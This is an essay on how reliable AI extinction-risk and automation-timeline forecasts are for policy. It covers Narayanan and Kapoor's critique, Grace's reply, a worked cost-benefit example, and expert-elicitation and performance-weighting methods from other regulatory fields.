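Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so an official who acts on a forecast must be able to explain where the number came from. If she restricted the open release of AI models, for example, companies and users would be worse off now to prevent a speculative harm later, and they could fairly ask why. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to the same forecasts as academic research or as an aid to private firms.

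"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" identifies only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, theory, and the forecaster's own judgment. An insurer relies on past cases, estimating a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. A different set of records might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Extinction through AI has no comparable cases. People have suggested comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

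Forecasters can sometimes use theory to estimate a risk when there are no past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate roughly what size would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technical progress and government, and no such theory exists for these. The nearest attempts, models such as Cotra's that base their forecasts on the human brain, don't cover loss of control.

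The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, not quantitative models.

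A good track record can justify trusting forecasts that come without reasons, as in election forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build a useful record on very rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows the exact probability, and another, G, who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the true risk is one in a million, G overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. Suppose F and G answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. For F to have a 95% chance of scoring better, they would need about a trillion questions under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

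These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, as in a tournament, luck on questions where they agree would cancel out. By a rough calculation, about a hundred thousand questions would then be enough, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%. No forecaster has such a record on AI, so the argument still holds, but the obstacle is smaller than the figure of a trillion questions implies.

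Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who overstates a rare risk loses almost nothing, so an unsure forecaster scores best by answering near the top of her range. People who believe AI will change the world are also more likely to work on it. Combining many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' aggregate answers.

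### How much of this applies to timelines

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, can inform policy. Forecasters can build a track record on these milestones, and the policies in question, such as preparing for economic disruption, need less justification than a halt to AI development.

The problem of rare events mostly doesn't apply to timelines. F and G differ only below 1%, and the probabilities in a timeline are usually 10%, 20% or 50%. A forecaster who says 10% when the true chance is 20% would probably fall behind a perfect forecaster within about 150 shared questions. The shortage of comparable cases is more serious. AI has mastered many narrow tasks, so forecasts of the next one have some record to draw on, but machines have never taken over every occupation. The criticism of theory applies in full, because researchers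 built the brain-based models in order to forecast timelines.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to milestone forecasts is about definitions. In 2024 the Metaculus community gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but didn't think it was important, because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and exam results don't show whether AI can replace workers. The AI Impacts questions are instead about machines that can do every task or every occupation. Such machines would matter, but it would be hard to verify that they exist, and the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations suggests that the two groups of respondents pictured different things.

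### Grace's reply, and what both sides accept

Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that a government can't avoid guessing. Her argument is also a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose own advice supports it. They reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader was happy with policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to help if the risk is high too.

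Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. For that reason, they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. Someone who thinks inaction needs just as much justification will want the best available guess, even a poor one. Better surveys wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about political principle.

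Grace writes that individual researchers' forecasts must be fairly inaccurate on average, because they vary so widely. She thinks a worrying estimate is often more a reason for "urgent more dedicated analysis" of the issue than for acting on the exact number.

Neither side thinks governments should base policy on an exact survey figure. Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept an estimate as a sign that some experts think the risk is significant, which is close to Grace's main reason for publishing hers. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates. The two sides still disagree about whether the combined numbers help officials or mislead them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist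 only for a probability about a thousand times lower.

### A measure that pays off only by 2048

Suppose a government can spend $3 billion on a scheme to protect workers. The scheme will save $10 billion if full automation becomes feasible by about 2048, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of this is p, the expected saving is p × $10 billion, so the scheme is worth its cost if p is above 30%. The table applies this rule to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, using the published results and Adamczewski's reanalysis. Figures marked "about" are linear interpolations between published points.

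| Forecast used | Chance by about 2048 | Expected net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task), mean | 50% | $2.0 billion | Act |
| Both questions pooled, mean | about 34% | $0.4 billion | Act |
| Both questions pooled, median | 20% | –$1.0 billion | Wait |
| FAOL (every occupation), mean | about 18% | –$1.2 billion | Wait |

An official could therefore justify either decision with the same survey, depending on which question they use and how they combine the answers. The two middle rows use the same answers, but changing from the mean to the median reverses the decision.

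Using the median amounts to letting the experts vote, because the median is above 30% only if more than half of them would approve the scheme. The mean also reflects how strongly they disagree. If the official thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, her expected saving is the average of the savings the experts would calculate, which depends on the mean of their probabilities. This is a good reason to prefer the mean for decisions about money, unless she thinks the experts with extreme answers are overconfident.

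If the scheme cost $500 million, the threshold would fall to 5%, and the scheme would be worth funding under all four forecasts. The official could then act without deciding who is right about the date, even though the experts would still disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, so they would consider the scheme a waste even at $100 million.

The example also shows when Grace's closer analysis is worth paying for. Suppose the official thinks that 20% and 50% are equally likely to be right. If she acts on the average, 35%, her expected gain is $0.5 billion. If she could first learn from a study which figure was right, she would go ahead only at 50%, and her expected gain would be half of $2 billion, or $1 billion. The study would be worth up to the difference, $0.5 billion. No real study would give such a clear answer, so its value would be lower. A study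 would be worth nothing for the cheaper scheme, because she would go ahead whatever the result.

None of these calculations uses the median year, the figure readers see most often. The median for the pooled answers is 2073, from which the official can conclude only that the chance of automation by 2048 is below 50%. The chance could be 20%, as Adamczewski found, or almost zero if the experts were all confident that automation would come in the 2070s. With a 2048 deadline, a median year is enough to justify a measure only if it falls before 2048 and the measure's threshold is below 50%. It is enough to rule one out only if it falls after 2048 and the threshold is 50% or more. The HLMI median of 2047 settles the matter only because it falls just before the deadline, and it wouldn't if the deadline were 2040.

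The threshold is the cost of a measure divided by its benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about applying this method to extinction because some people value humanity's survival so highly that the threshold falls almost to zero, and then nearly any probability justifies nearly any policy. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational even if the chance that he exists is tiny, because the reward is infinite. The decision would then depend on probabilities far below 1%, where forecasters' skill is hardest to test. This problem is much smaller for timelines, because the losses from being unprepared for automation are large but finite.

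### How other fields question their experts

Other regulators routinely use experts' subjective probabilities. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires them in almost every assessment. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024), which concerns ice sheets and sea-level rise, notes that analysts of nuclear accidents, earthquakes and volcanoes have always worked with too little data and unvalidated models. By that standard, governments can still consult experts about AI despite the poor evidence, but they have reason to question those experts more carefully.

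Such careful questioning is usually called expert elicitation. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014), by Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, examines when governments should use it. In his slides from the same year, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan says that it can't replace research but can guide decisions that must be made before the research is finished.

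Morgan gives the example of an interviewer asking a colleague how long it takes to drive to the airport. The interviewer first asks for the longest plausible time, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When the interviewer asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a trip that took 60 minutes and raises his maximum to 65. The interviewer leaves the best estimate until last, because people tend to stay too close to the first number they give. In Morgan's own interviews, a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature often sits in and mentions studies that conflict with the expert's answer.

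AI Impacts respondents spent about 15 minutes on the questionnaire, and nobody challenged their answers. An interviewer could ask a researcher about both tasks and occupations, point out any inconsistency and record how she resolves it. Twenty such interviews might reveal more about why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ by 69 years than another thousand questionnaires would.

Morgan also chooses experts and presents their forecasts differently from the surveys. He picks experts to cover every major school of thought rather than to form a statistically representative sample of the profession. He prefers to show their forecasts side by side, because if experts rely on different theories, a combined curve may represent nobody's judgment. Doing this for AI would let officials see each forecast with its reasons, which is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

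However, interviews can't supply knowledge that the experts lack. Morgan's first condition is that somebody must have predictive expertise on the topic, and he grows more doubtful that anyone does as questions move from natural science towards people's behaviour. The AI Impacts questions exclude employers' decisions by telling respondents to think about feasibility, but progress still depends on investment, regulation and war. Elicitation would probably work better for technical parts of the problem, such as how soon robots will match human hands, than for the date of AGI.

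His evidence does count against Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that experts might express their fears without numbers. When senior members of a science advisory board at the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers differed by a factor of about ten thousand. Some members' "likely" included probabilities that others called "not likely". People could misread Khan's 15% too, but without it nobody would have known what she meant by optimism.

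### Weighting experts by test questions

Morgan's method leaves the official to decide which experts to believe. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, developed a way to decide by testing them. Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert typically gives a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. An expert whose ranges miss on five of the ten test questions is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 tests. The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow enough to be useful.

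Governments and scientists have weighted experts' judgments by their performance on test questions when assessing nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) reviewed 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133, about a quarter, passed the usual statistical test of accuracy, though most studies had at least one who did. To check the weights, they calculated them from 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less accurate statistically, but much more precise.

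They also shuffled answers at random between the members of each panel to test whether the best experts had just been lucky. If luck explained the differences, real panels would look like shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, when chance would produce only two or three such cases. Some experts are better than others, and equal weighting ignores this. But Burgman and Wintle report that specialists still disagree about the merits of weighting by performance.

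An AI panel could easily collect test questions, since benchmark scores and company revenues become known every few months. But skill on these questions may not carry over to AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections is no reason to believe her about aliens. Cooke and colleagues can't rule out the same problem in their own fields, because they usually have to check experts' weights on more test questions rather than on the quantities the government wanted to know.

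A recent study suggests that the weights might not change the forecasts much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to AI models would succeed at all three, but only 5.2% did. Superforecasters came closest, and virologists did worst. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for those who had predicted the trial best, a small difference given that the middle half of answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

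Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on questions settled by 2025 was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk. Cooke's method therefore looks more promising for forecasts a few years ahead, such as AI's electricity use or its effect on employment. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking experts about quantities they might observe directly, and those quantities fit that description far better than a date for HLMI does.

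### What would change the forecast

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that a single probability doesn't show officials how much a measure would change the outcome, which is also a problem for timelines. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of a catastrophic impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to prepare. For AI, it is hard even to define what happens without safety measures, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

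Conditional questions are a partial answer. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute piloted them with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question, which the 2026 international report cites, was whether AI would make six years' worth of progress in two years at some point before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", the extra computing power that older methods would need to match a newer model.

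| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Under this assumption, the two groups almost agreed. The experts' median hardly changed, perhaps because they already expected AI to reach that level, so such a result would mainly surprise the superforecasters. Success on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, would have given neither group much new information, since many participants expected it by 2027.

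The pilot was less helpful about how rapid progress would affect society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress would become ten times faster. So even if officials knew how fast AI would progress, they would still face disagreement about the consequences, which matters more for choosing protective measures. The groups had only eight and ten people, so a single changed answer can move a median noticeably, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

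Parry and colleagues asked forecasters conditional questions about a repeatable trial. If newer AI models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A health ministry could use this to decide in advance how to respond to the next trial. When the forecasters learned the first trial's disappointing result, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial result may not fully explain these changes.

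The conditions in both studies were facts about AI, whereas RAND recommends asking how likely an event would be under each possible policy. That is closer to what a minister needs, but the answers can mislead. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 1% chance. Strict licensing would halve either risk. Governments would introduce it 80% of the time if AI looked dangerous and 10% of the time if it looked safe. A perfect forecaster would give a 4.5% chance of catastrophe with licensing and 2.6% without it. Licensing would seem to increase the risk, because governments mostly adopt it when the danger is already high. To avoid this, researchers should ask what would happen if a government chose its policy at random.
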